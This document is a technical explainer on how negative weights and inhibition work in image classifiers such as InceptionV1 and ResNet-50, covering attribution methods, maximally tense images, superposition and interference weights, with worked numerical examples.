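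The first step has stronger support than the second. Schubert and colleagues tested it with synthetic images that had fine stripes on one side and coarse ones on the other, rotating the images and varying the ratio of the two frequencies. Each detector responded only within a limited range of orientations, as the weights suggest. The second step, in which unit 345 ignores which side is textured, is inferred from the weights, which are themselves products across a bottleneck. A signal from conv2d2 to unit 345 passes through three ReLUs (one in a bottleneck, one in mixed3a and one in another bottleneck), as well as a normalization and a pooling step near the start. The expanded grid therefore leaves out much more than the two ReLUs of the toy example.

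This case isn't rare. When Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the strength of their weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight of the top 20 helped detect some kind of boundary. They also observe that later neurons often ignore which side has the texture. The same cancellation can hide inhibition. Unit 314, which detects double boundaries, has strong negative weights from high-low frequency detectors at certain angles, again regardless of which side is textured. Schubert and colleagues interpret these weights as marking places where the object has to continue without a break. In the toy example, this corresponds to subtracting |L − R| from t instead of adding it, and the expanded weights are again zero.

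Positive and negative contributions can cancel wherever a later neuron responds to either of two alternatives that earlier neurons separate by inhibition. In the dog-head circuit, for example, an early feature for left-facing heads excites one of the two pathways into the final neuron and inhibits the other. Its expanded weight to the final neuron is one positive quantity minus another, so it could be small even if the feature matters a great deal.

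### Gradients in place of products

Voss and colleagues name three techniques for such cases and leave the details to a future article. All three restore the ReLUs and examine the gradient, which includes only the paths whose ReLUs are all active on a given image. In the toy example, the gradient of t with respect to L is +1 when L is larger than R and −1 when L is smaller.

Researchers can look for the "best case", the largest gradient between two neurons that any input can produce. This shows whether the earlier neuron can ever excite the later one, and the most negative gradient shows whether it can ever inhibit it. For L and t, the two values are +1 and −1, so L can both excite and inhibit t. When a path crosses only one layer of ReLUs, the sum of the positive products gives a quick upper limit. That limit may be unreachable, because one route may need a smooth right side and another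 a textured one. Finding the true maximum requires a search, and the 32 bottleneck neurons at a single position already allow about four billion combinations of open and closed ReLUs, many of which may not occur for any image. Searching by optimization has the same weakness as feature visualization, since the resulting image may not resemble any photograph. Even a maximum found on a real photograph doesn't show whether the situation is common or rare.

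Computing the gradient on a particular image takes much less computation and avoids that problem, since the image is given. The gradient shows which way the later neuron would move if the earlier one changed slightly on that image. With one layer, it can be zero where an inhibitor matters, but it can have the wrong sign only when there are at least two layers. For example, if L is 5 and R is 3, then t is 2. The gradient with respect to L is +1, and activation times gradient is +5 for L and −3 for R, which add up to exactly 2. Yet removing L raises t from 2 to 3, because m1 closes and m2 opens as L falls past 3, and lowering L further then raises t.

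Attributions can add up correctly even when one of them has a misleading sign. Hamblin and colleagues used activation times gradient on InceptionV1 and found that the sum of the attributions for a class score tracks the score closely in all but the earliest layers. In the toy example, the attributions track t perfectly, but L's attribution still has the opposite sign to the effect of deleting L. For the curve detector 3b:379, Hamblin and colleagues measure attribution in the layer just before the unit and compare it with the unit's pre-activation. The unit's own ReLU therefore doesn't set the attributions to zero when it is closed, although closed ReLUs in the bottleneck still block the routes through them.

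The remaining technique is to compute the gradient on many images and factor the results into a few typical cases. Averaging the gradients would hide these cases. If texture is as often on the left as on the right, the gradients for L and R are (+1, −1) on half the images and (−1, +1) on the other half, so their average is (0, 0), the same as the expanded weights. A researcher can avoid this cancellation by listing the positive and negative parts of each gradient separately and applying non-negative matrix factorization, which rebuilds a table from a few patterns that can be added but never subtracted. This produces one pattern in which L excites and R inhibits, and another in which the roles are reversed.

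Factoring gradients requires a gradient for every image and a choice of how many patterns to allow. The result depends on the collection of images, and a rare case may not show up in it. Somebody also has to work out what each pattern stands for. Voss and colleagues report similar problems when they factor weights instead. For a boundary detector, the basic method puts the detectors of both transitions into one component, which is hard to analyse, and the components no longer correspond to the individual neurons to which the ReLUs apply.

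Hamblin and colleagues come close to this third technique with what they call an attribution atlas. For a chosen unit, they compute attributions on 100,000 ImageNet training images and keep the 10,000 images with the largest attributions. They arrange these on a map so that images with similar attributions are close together, divide the map into a grid, average the attributions within each cell, and generate a picture for each average. Because each average includes only neighbours, two opposite cases should fall in different cells and not cancel out. A person then has to judge from the map of pictures what excites and what inhibits the unit.

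For the boundary detector, the decisive test would compute attributions from conv2d2 to unit 345. If Voss and colleagues are right, boundaries with texture on the left should form a separate group from those with texture on the right, and the attribution from conv2d2 89 at a given position should have opposite signs in the two groups.

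## Checking on images whether an inhibitory weight acts

An inhibitory weight changes a neuron's output only on some images, so a check of the weight has to include them. An obvious choice is the images on which the neuron's pre-activation is lowest. Researchers often show a few of these beside the most exciting images to characterise a neuron, and some experiments count a neuron as interpretable if people can tell which of the two sets a new image belongs to.

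### Why the most inhibiting images are a poor choice

Take a neuron with a bias of −1 and three photographs that supply it with different amounts of excitation and inhibition:

| Photograph | Excitation | Inhibition | Pre-activation | Output | Output without the inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | −2 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Photograph A has the lowest pre-activation and is the only one on which the inhibition doesn't change the output. Its pre-activation is −10 with the inhibition and −2 without it, and the ReLU turns both into 0. This is one reason Hamblin and colleagues give for setting the most inhibiting images aside. Photograph B is far more informative, because the neuron would output 7 without the inhibition.

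They also argue that people can't relate these images to the ones that excite the feature. To test this, they took 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1: conv2d0 (the first convolution), mixed4a and mixed5a. Each feature was a direction in a layer's activations rather than a single neuron. To find these directions, they sorted the layer's activations on many images into 1,000 clusters and took the cluster centres. On each trial, a volunteer saw six image patches that strongly excite a feature, next to nine new patches. One was another strongly exciting patch, one was the most inhibiting patch in the ImageNet validation set, and seven were distractors with a modest effect on the feature. The volunteer picked the exciting patch, then the inhibiting one, and was given the correct answers.

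The 48 volunteers picked out the exciting patch well in all three layers. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting patch in conv2d0 than in mixed4a and mixed5a (p ≈ 0.00001).

The volunteers saw only examples of what excites a feature, so the experiment tests whether they could work out its opposite from those examples. It doesn't show that the inhibiting images are meaningless, because a feature's most inhibiting patches could all resemble one another even if nobody could guess them from the exciting ones. The argument from the ReLU is stronger, and it holds however coherent the images look.

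### E+, E− and maximally tense images

Photograph B is a maximally tense image: it strongly excites and strongly inhibits the same feature at once. The pre-activation alone can't identify such images, because weak excitation and weak inhibition can also produce a value of −2. Hamblin and colleagues therefore separate the two influences. If h_i is an activation in an earlier layer and z is the pre-activation of the neuron under study, they compute

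```
S_i = h_i · ∂z/∂h_i              (attribution of activation i)
E+  = sum of all positive S_i
E−  = sum of the sizes of all negative S_i
E   = E+ − E−
```

The index i runs over every channel and every position in the earlier layer. An image is maximally tense if E+ and E− are both large. The same definitions apply to a feature that is a direction in a layer, where z is the feature's value before the ReLU.

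On photograph B, E+ is 8 and E− is 9. The neuron's ReLU is closed, but this doesn't affect either value because both use the gradient of z rather than of the output.

To find examples for three units, Hamblin and colleagues considered only images whose pre-activation was within half a standard deviation below zero. From these they took the ten with the largest total of E+ and E−. This filter is sensible because when the pre-activation is just below zero, removing even a moderate part of the inhibition would make the neuron fire.

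For a single stored weight between adjacent layers, S_i is exactly the weight times the activation. Removing that input therefore changes the output from ReLU(z) to ReLU(z − S_i).

### Why the attributions do not add up to the pre-activation

On photograph B, E is 8 − 9 = −1, but the pre-activation is −2. The difference is the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the general rule. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and it follows that the output equals the input times the gradient, summed over all inputs. With biases, there is a second sum:

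```
z = Σ_i h_i · ∂z/∂h_i  +  Σ_j b_j · ∂z/∂b_j
```

The index j runs over every bias between the earlier layer and z, including the neuron's own. The equation is exact on every image. E is the first sum, so it excludes the biases' contribution.

The gap can vary between images, and then it can change their ranking, which a constant gap would not. For example, suppose a1 reaches the neuron through a bottleneck neuron, m = ReLU(a1 − 1), and z = 2m − 3·a2 − 1. The gap varies because the bias of m contributes to z only when m is positive. With a1 = 4 and a2 = 1, the attributions are +8 and −3, so E is 5 while z is 2, a gap of −3. With a1 = 0.5 and a2 = 1, m is 0 and the attributions are 0 and −3, so E is −3 while z is −4, a gap of −1.

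To measure how much this matters in practice, Hamblin and colleagues chose 20 class scores at random and computed the correlation between each score and E over the whole ImageNet validation set, in several networks and at every ReLU layer. The correlation was close to 1 in most layers, lower in the very early ones, and drastically lower at the pixels. Some decline is unsurprising given the equation, because each extra layer adds biases whose gradients vary from image to image. The local response normalization near the start of InceptionV1 adds further error because it isn't piecewise linear. Hamblin and colleagues point to the nonlinear relationship between pixel intensities and the features of later layers.

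A high correlation is enough for choosing images, but it doesn't show that each attribution is right, because errors in individual attributions can cancel in the sum, as they did for |L − R|. The test also used class scores, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden neurons.

Batch normalization, a step common in networks built after InceptionV1, weakens the relationship. It subtracts from each channel a mean recorded during training and divides by a recorded measure of spread. Hamblin and colleagues compared versions of a network called VGG11 with and without batch normalization, and the correlation was much lower with it. They don't explain why, but Srinivas and Fleuret's work suggests a likely reason, which is that the recorded means act as additional biases. In the networks Srinivas and Fleuret examined, these added biases were often much larger than the ordinary biases. InceptionV1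 as Szegedy and colleagues designed it has no batch normalization, but anyone repeating the analysis on a later network would need to check the correlation first.

### Two kinds of tension in a curve detector

Hamblin and colleagues applied the method to 3b:379, the curve detector from the Circuits articles. For each validation image, they plotted E+ against E− for the activation at the centre of the neuron's map. Images with high E+ and low E− show curves in the preferred orientation, and images with low E+ and high E− show curves in the opposing orientation, as the Circuits articles had found. Images with both values near zero show even patches of colour.

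The tense images fall into two groups. Hamblin and colleagues separated them by mapping where the excitation and inhibition come from. At each position, they summed the positive and negative attributions separately across channels.

In the first group, each image has a curve of the preferred kind where it excites the neuron and an inhibitory curve elsewhere in the receptive field (the part of the image that can affect the neuron). These images are easy to understand, and they are the best support so far for the account in *Zoom In*. They show the opposing curve together with enough excitation for its negative weights to affect the neuron's output, which the images with the lowest pre-activations could not show.

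In the second group, some channels excite the neuron and others inhibit it at the same position. A map marks the same spot for both, so it helps little here. Hamblin and colleagues therefore generated separate pictures of the two influences. They started from noise or the photograph itself and changed the pixels until the earlier layer's activations lined up with the positive attributions alone, then did the same for the negative ones. They tested this on ten tense images for each of 20 random units in each of five layers. The pictures made from positive attributions raised the unit's activation, and those made from negative attributions lowered it.

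That check shows that the pictures contain something that excites or inhibits the unit, but not that the original photograph contains a nameable thing that the network is excluding. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrate with toy models that interference between overlapping features can also make E+ and E− large at once. Interference would be hardest to rule out in the second group.

The case study also doesn't remove an inhibitory input and record whether the neuron then fires. For 3b:379, we can't determine this from the attributions alone. The neuron sits behind a bottleneck, so removing a source may switch ReLUs between the two on or off. The subtraction that works for a stored weight therefore gives only an estimate.

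### Low frequencies and neuron 3b:9

The interpretation of neuron 3b:9 depends on the choice of images. An image generated to make its pre-activation as low as possible contains low spatial frequencies, meaning broad, smooth variations in brightness. Hamblin and colleagues reject the conclusion that the negative weights are there to make the neuron respond negatively to smooth areas, because the neuron can't pass on a negative response.

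They look instead at the attribution atlas, their map of images with similar attributions, in the region where excitation and inhibition meet. Each picture in the atlas combines the positive and negative influences from one part of the map, and its border colour shows the activation it produces when fed back into the network. In this region, the pictures contain both what excites 3b:9 and the low frequencies that inhibit it, and the neuron responds only moderately. On this account, the negative weights reduce the response to patterns that would otherwise excite the neuron strongly.

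This hypothesis is more useful than "low frequencies inhibit 3b:9" because it predicts that the response to such patterns should rise when the negative weights are removed. It should also be easier to test than the claim about 3b:379. Channel 9 is among the first 128 channels of mixed3b, which come from the 1×1 branch, so stored weights connect it directly to mixed3a. The subtraction above then gives the exact effect of each input. Photographs would be better for this test than the atlas pictures, which are synthetic.

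### When activation times gradient is wrong

An attribution can greatly exaggerate a unit's effect. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call this overshooting and illustrate it with a unit whose activation y passes through max(y − 1, 0). Activation times gradient overshoots when y is just above the threshold of 1. At y = 1.01, the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so the attribution is 1.01, about a hundred times the effect of removing the unit, because it again leaves out the bias, here −1. The paper instead sets y to 1 − ε, slightly below the threshold, and gives the unit an attribution of 1 − ε, but the ReLU is closed there and the gradient is 0, so activation times gradient correctly gives 0.

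Overshooting can also make an image look tense when it isn't. Suppose a source s feeds a bottleneck neuron m = ReLU(s − 1), which connects to a later neuron with weight −3. At s = 1.1, m is only 0.1 and lowers the later pre-activation by 0.3, but the attribution of s is −3.3. With several such sources, E− could be large on an image where the later neuron receives little inhibition.

The opposite error is to miss an effect entirely. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), in which x silences an inhibitor. At x = 2, the inhibitor is 0, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so x gets an attribution of 0. If x were 0, the inhibitor would fire and the output would fall to 0.

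Integrated gradients handles both cases. It moves in small steps along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real image. The version for hidden units, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call conductance, multiplies the change in the unit's activation at each step by the gradient at that point, then sums the products. For y = 1.01, the gradient is 0 until y passes 1, so the result is 0.01. For the silenced inhibitor, the gradient is 1 until x reaches 1, so the result for x is 1, which is exactly the difference it makes. Across a whole layer, the results add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the image.

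But integrated gradients can still miss conditional inhibition. The table compares three attributions for the inhibitor a2 with its actual effect on the output. It uses the earlier neuron, which has a bias of −1, a weight of 2 from a1 and a weight of −3 from a2. The activation of a2 stays at 1, and the baseline sets both inputs to zero.

| a1 | Activation times gradient of the output | Activation times gradient of the pre-activation | Integrated gradients of the output | Actual effect |
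|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

At a1 = 1 the inhibitor silences a neuron that would otherwise fire, yet integrated gradients gives the inhibitor an attribution of 0. Excitation and inhibition rise together from the baseline to the image, so the ReLU outputs 0 along the whole path. The attributions still add up correctly because the output is 0 at both ends. Here, only the attribution for the pre-activation reflects the inhibitor, but it is −3 in every row, so it has to be read alongside the pre-activation itself.

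The result also depends on the baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret give a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives attributions of (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The input with the larger attribution changes from x2 to x1, although the function has the same gradient at both points. Their function jumps at some other inputs, so no ReLU network can compute it exactly, but a ReLU network can compute x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1), which gives the same attributions.

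Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the measures with ablation in GoogLeNet. On 100 validation images, they silenced the ten channels that each measure ranked highest, one at a time, and recorded how much the score for the network's top class fell. The correlation with this fall was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, and 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that silencing one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient, so the test favours activation times gradient. Conductance did better when they trained small classifiers on the highest-ranked channels. With five channels, accuracy over four sets of classes was 69 per cent for conductance and 57 per cent for activation times gradient.

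The bias they warn about is hardly a fault if the question is what one inhibitory input does while everything else stays the same. A more serious problem is that the highest-ranked channels probably raise the score, so the 0.92 is weak evidence about inhibition. A similar test on the channels with the most negative attributions would be more useful. Silencing those channels should raise the score.

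### Contribution decomposition in ResNet-50

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applied integrated gradients to hidden channels on a much larger scale. They studied ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they computed how much every channel in selected blocks contributed to the score of the top class, using ten steps from the baseline to the image. They then summed each channel's contributions over all positions to get one number per channel and image.

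To find channels that act together, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions. It approximates each image's list of contributions as a sum of a few learned patterns, which they call modes. The dictionary has three times as many modes as there are channels. The reconstructions explained about 85 per cent of the variance in the contributions, averaged over layers.

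A channel's contribution to the class score can differ in sign from its weight. A channel with a negative weight to an inhibitor can contribute positively, because it removes inhibition. The same channel can contribute positively on one image and negatively on another, although its weights don't change. A fur channel, for example, could raise the score for "collie" on a photograph of a collie and lower the score for "taxi" on a photograph of a taxi. To check an inhibitory weight between two neurons, a researcher would have to measure the contribution to the later neuron's pre-activation instead of the class score, because the contribution to the class score combines that weight with everything after it.

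Melander and colleagues also separated the positive and negative contributions within each channel before summing them over positions. In early layers the two totals were strongly correlated, so channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. The correlation weakened with depth, and late channels were more likely to have contributions of mainly one sign. They suggest that early channels, like some cells in the retina, contribute with both signs to remove the redundancy between neighbouring parts of an image, which have similar edges and textures. A simpler explanation may be that both totals grow with the channel's activity, because an early channel affects the class score through many paths of both signs.

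To test whether the modes matter, Melander and colleagues found the modes that best matched each class and changed the channels with the largest weights in them. For the class "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but largely preserved it on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could classify black widows but not other classes. Across classes, the contribution modes were more reliable for finding the necessary channels than modes computed from activations.

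These tests provide little evidence about inhibition, though, because Melander and colleagues built the modes from positive contributions only. Removing channels that raise a score should lower that score. The test that keeps only the selected channels has another problem. A network that labeled every photograph "black widow" would also be right about all black widows and wrong about everything else. Accuracy on the target class can't reveal this, but it would show up in the number of false alarms, which the banana detector's negative weights are supposed to prevent.

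In the deeper half of a vision transformer, a different kind of image classifier, Melander and colleagues found that removing the features whose activations best matched a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. They suggest that some features respond to a class but act against it. If so, naming a unit by the images that excite it would misrepresent its effect on the output.

A contribution near zero can also hide inhibition. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) split a neuron's contribution among the individual paths to the output. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they chose a first-layer neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for 3. Its contribution was small because strong paths cancelled. Its 16,384 onward paths carried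 about as much excitation and inhibition to the score for 3 as to the scores for 8 and 9, where the net effects were large. Liu and colleagues conclude that excitation and inhibition are "properties of paths, not units".

That comparison between scores is the convincing evidence. They also report that the excitatory and inhibitory totals are larger for paths than for neurons, but this alone is weak evidence of interaction, because splitting a sum more finely can never make these totals smaller. For a stored weight between adjacent layers there is only one path, so the difficulty arises only when we ask how the later neuron affects the class score.

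### Counting the images on which a weight acts

Three counts over a random sample of images show how often a stored weight w matters. They require only the recorded activations and pre-activations. Sampling one random position per image is best, because neighbouring positions contain nearly the same thing.

The first count is how often the source fires at the matching position. If it almost never does, the weight rarely has any effect, however negative it is. The second is how often r = z − w·a, the pre-activation the target would have without this input, is above zero. For an inhibitory weight, this happens at least as often as the target fires. The third is how often the source fires and r is above zero on the same image. The weight lowers the output on exactly these images, each time by the smaller of |w|·a and r.

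Suppose a sample of 10,000 images gives these counts:

| Condition | Images |
|---|---|
| Source fires | 2,000 |
| Target fires | 1,000 |
| Target would fire without this input | 1,300 |
| Source fires and target would fire without this input | 700 |

The weight acts on 700 images, 7 per cent of the sample. It silences the target on 300 of them and only weakens the response on the other 400. If the source fired independently of whether the target would otherwise fire, we would expect an overlap of about 260 images (20 per cent of 1,300), so 700 is more than twice the expected number. If the overlap were only 5 images, the weight would hardly matter on this sample, even if the source still fired on 2,000 images and the target would still fire on 1,300 without this input.

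The third count has to be measured on images, because the first two don't determine it. It also depends on which images are used. For example, a weight that separates two breeds of dog will act far more often on ImageNet than on photographs of streets.

If a bottleneck lies between the two neurons, w·a no longer gives the input to remove. Instead, the researcher has to set the source to zero, rerun the bottleneck and use the target's resulting pre-activation as r. The overlap may then include images on which the source raises the target, so the researcher has to count those images separately.

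An overlap well above chance suggests that the source tends to be active when the target would otherwise respond, as a duck feature should be for a banana detector. But many neurons fire more on busy, high-contrast images, which could alone raise the overlap above chance. A fair baseline is the target's overlap with other neurons in the source's layer that fire about equally often. If their overlap is just as large, the source's overlap isn't evidence that the weight excludes anything in particular.

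## Negative weights that cancel interference between polysemantic neurons

A researcher can count the images on which a negative weight lowers a neuron's output, but describing what the weight inhibits requires a label for the neuron at each end. Many neurons in InceptionV1 have no single label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A negative weight between two such neurons may have nothing to do with telling similar objects apart.

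### One sign for 25 connections

Olah and colleagues point out in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered individually. All 25 have the same sign because the weight is a single number.

Suppose 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, had a weight of −2 to a later neuron that responds to dog heads and buses. That one weight would apply to all six pairings of their features. Having cat faces inhibit dog heads makes sense as a way to tell the animals apart, but the same weight would also make cat legs inhibit buses, which has no obvious purpose. Training could have made the weight negative because of one pairing, with inhibition in the other five as a side effect.

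Olah and colleagues suspect that polysemantic neurons are useful to the network. Their evidence is that mixed4c contains a pure car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network has already separated cars from dogs before it mixes them, so the mixing seems avoidable. They call this superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A layer of n neurons can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

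Interference is the unwanted response that one feature causes in the readout of another because their directions overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) measures this overlap by the inner product of the two directions, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A positive inner product is harmful because it raises a feature's readout when only the other feature is present. A negative one lowers the readout, but a ReLU removes that error if the correct readout is zero.

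### A dog, a car and a boat

Suppose neuron n1 responds to dogs and cars, n2 responds only to dogs, and a later neuron detects cars by computing ReLU(n1 − n2). The weight of −1 on n2 cancels the input that dogs add through n1, which reaches the car neuron only because n1 also responds to cars. In a photograph of a dog, n1 and n2 are both 1, so the car neuron's pre-activation is 0, as it would be without the dog. If the dog is next to a car, n1 is 2 and n2 is 1, so the car neuron outputs 1, the same as for the car alone. Someone who has correctly labelled n2 as a dog neuron will interpret its negative weight as "dogs inhibit cars", even though the dog has no net effect in either photograph.

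Two features in two neurons don't need superposition. To get three features, let n2 respond to boats as well:

| Photograph | n1 | n2 | Car: ReLU(n1 − n2) | Boat: ReLU(n2 − n1) | Dog: ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two neurons now identify any of the three objects when it appears alone. A car and a boat together activate the neurons the same way a dog does, so the scheme works only if cars and boats rarely appear in the same photograph. Olah and colleagues state the same condition for cars and dogs.

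The weight from n2 to the car neuron now improves the car detector only on photographs of dogs, where it cancels interference. For a boat, it lowers the car neuron's pre-activation from 0 to −1, which doesn't change the output. When a car and a boat appear together, it wrongly reduces the car neuron's output to 0.

Networks can also deal with interference without a negative weight. The dog neuron in the table receives an input of 1 when only a car is present, and its bias of −1 cancels that input. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small network with 100 features, each active 2 per cent of the time, that shrinks all its outputs to about 0.81 of the correct value. This reduces the leakage into the many inactive outputs but slightly underestimates the active one. Overlap between features doesn't always need to be removed, because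 it can strengthen the correct response when the features are correlated, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). So knowing that a layer stores its features in superposition isn't enough to conclude that a particular negative weight in the next layer cancels interference.

### The same E+ and E− from real exclusion

Compare this with a detector that has to exclude a similar-looking object. Suppose it detects cars by adding a wheel neuron and subtracting a bicycle neuron, and each of these responds to only one thing:

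| Detector | Photograph | E+ | E− | Output | Output without the negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 − n2 | Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| n1 − n2 | Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheels − bicycles | Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheels − bicycles | Bicycle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The photographs of the dog and the bicycle produce identical numbers. They are equally tense, and both make the detector fire if we remove the negative weight. The bicycle excites the car detector because it has wheels, as a car does, while the dog excites it only because of how the earlier layer stores features.

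This is a problem when using maximally tense images to explain inhibition. Someone who searched the dog photograph for a part that resembles a car would be looking for something that isn't there. Hamblin and colleagues raise this objection to their own method and trained small networks to test whether such misleading attributions arise.

### Absolute values with too few neurons

One of their tasks was to compute the absolute values of six separate numbers. It suits the purpose because no input has any bearing on another input's output, so there is nothing to exclude. Two hidden neurons per number are enough for an exact answer:

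```
|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
```

Twelve hidden neurons can therefore do the whole task without any negative weights to the outputs. Hamblin and colleagues trained networks with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons, with ReLUs on both the hidden neurons and the outputs. Each input was zero 99 per cent of the time, so two inputs were seldom active together. (Their appendix says the remaining inputs ranged from 0 to 1, presumably a slip for −1 to 1, since they also test negative inputs and taking the absolute value of a positive number doesn't change it.) Training on such sparse data often went badly, so for each size they started from 1,000 random seeds and kept the best network.

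They then switched on one input at a time, as +1 and as −1, and computed E+ and E− from the hidden layer to each of the six outputs. In the network with 12 hidden neurons, each input excites its own output and has no attribution to any other. In the smaller networks, inputs also excite and inhibit outputs other than their own, and these attributions increase as the hidden layer shrinks. E+ exceeds E− only for the correct output, so only that output fires.

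The task doesn't require the networks to exclude anything, so the inhibition in the smaller ones comes from the shortage of neurons. It cancels the interference, at least when only one input is active. Hamblin and colleagues checked all 729 input combinations of −1, 0 and 1 and found no error with 12 hidden neurons. The smaller networks made errors that grew with the number of active inputs, much as the car detector above fails when a boat appears beside the car.

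The second task was XOR on six independent pairs of inputs, with one output per pair and the same four hidden layer sizes. XOR needs a negative weight no matter how many neurons are available. With 12 hidden neurons, switching on both inputs of a pair excites that pair's output through an "or" neuron and inhibits it through an "and" neuron. In the two-neuron XOR network given earlier, E+ and E− are both 2 for this input. Nothing else in the network with 12 hidden neurons is tense. In the smaller networks, the same input also produces large attributions of both signs to the five unrelated outputs.

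When a network has enough neurons, a tense input reliably marks an exclusion that the task requires. A network with too few neurons contains both required exclusion and cancelled interference, and E+ and E− look alike for both. Hamblin and colleagues could tell them apart only because they had designed the tasks and knew which inputs belonged to which output, and nobody has that information for InceptionV1.

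### Tense images that many units share

For InceptionV1 itself, they looked for indirect evidence that a layer spreads a feature over many neurons. If it does, an image showing that feature should produce large positive and negative attributions for many later units, related to the feature or not. In the extreme case, the feature activates every neuron in its layer equally, so it both excites and inhibits every later unit that has weights of both signs.

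To measure how far units share their images, Hamblin and colleagues defined a uniqueness score:

```
U = (number of different images selected) / (n · m)
```

Here n is the number of units and m is the number of images selected for each. For example, selecting 100 images for each of 20 units gives 2,000 selections. U is 1 if all 2,000 images are different, 0.25 if only 500 are different, and 0.05 if every unit has the same 100.

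They took 20 random units in each layer. U was close to 1 at every depth when they selected the images that activate each unit most, but substantially lower in the deeper layers when they selected the images with the largest attributions in the preceding layer. Directions found by clustering gave a similar result. This agrees with a prediction they took from earlier work, that early layers should have less superposition because their features, such as edges, appear in most images.

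U also fell further when they measured the size of the attributions by adding up the absolute values, which gives E+ plus E−, than when they took the square root of the sum of squares. A hundred attributions of 0.1 have absolute values that add up to 10, but the square-root measure gives 1, the same as for a single attribution of 1. Adding absolute values therefore favours images whose attributions are spread thinly over many neurons, as superposition would spread them.

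The images that were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units tend to show one obvious subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. Hamblin and colleagues count this as evidence for superposition, because a photograph crowded with objects could have large attributions for many units just by containing many features.

It is weak evidence, though, because shared images could have other causes. An image that activates the earlier layer strongly will have large attributions for almost any later unit, even if no features overlap. A dog's face, for example, can activate separate detectors for eyes, snouts and fur. Excluding dogs may also be a useful function for many units, since dogs are so common in ImageNet. If 15 units all had negative weights that suppressed their responses to dogs, U would fall even without interference.

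### Weights that are themselves interference

More recent work from Anthropic uses a similar term for something different. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study weights from one feature to another, which they obtain by multiplying through the neurons in between. They call a weight an interference weight if it exists because the features overlap and the network would be no worse without it.

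In the boat example, multiplying through n2 gives a weight of −1 from the boat feature to the car detector. This is an interference weight, because it would be 0 if each feature had its own neuron. The stored weight from n2 to the car neuron therefore cancels interference from dogs but also creates interference from boats.

In their basic toy model, 100 features, each active 2 per cent of the time, pass through a space of 20 dimensions and come out again:

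```
x' = ReLU(WᵀW·x + b)
```

Each output should copy its own input, so ideally WᵀW would have positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An interference weight can be defined either as the difference between the observed weight and the ideal one, or as a weight whose removal doesn't increase the loss. When Olah, Turner and Conerly trained the model twice from different random seeds, the real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

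In a more complicated version, real weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not have separated the two. The original work describes all of this as very preliminary. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) has since reproduced the basic behaviour and used a new attribution method to rank the weights. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full model, which suggests that some of the discarded weights were harmful.

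Their result on features that never occur together is the most relevant to inhibition. They trained a model on two sets of 100 features, with only one set active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This may be because the ReLU turns any negative value into zero. While one set is active, every output of the other should be zero, so pushing those outputs far below zero doesn't increase the loss. If a researcher found such a weight between a whale feature and a bus feature, it would look like strong inhibition, but it would neither exclude a similar object nor cancel interference, and removing it might never change an output.

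In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer network trained on real text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million weights between tokens, positions and learned features. They scored each weight by how much it changes the predictions and by whether removing it raises the loss.

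The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. Although this weight is positive, it shows that a large weight in a trained network can be useless or harmful. Turner and colleagues removed the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect across the whole model, and the loss rose by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.4. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more.

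A feature in the same network that fires on line breaks in blocks of program code is a convincing case of exclusion. Its excitation comes mostly from the preceding code and is about as strong at other blank characters, such as spaces, as at line breaks. Negative weights from those other characters keep the feature silent there, and they are among its most helpful weights. To credit these weights properly, Turner and colleagues compare the feature's activation with what it would be if the weight were zero, instead of relying on the gradient.

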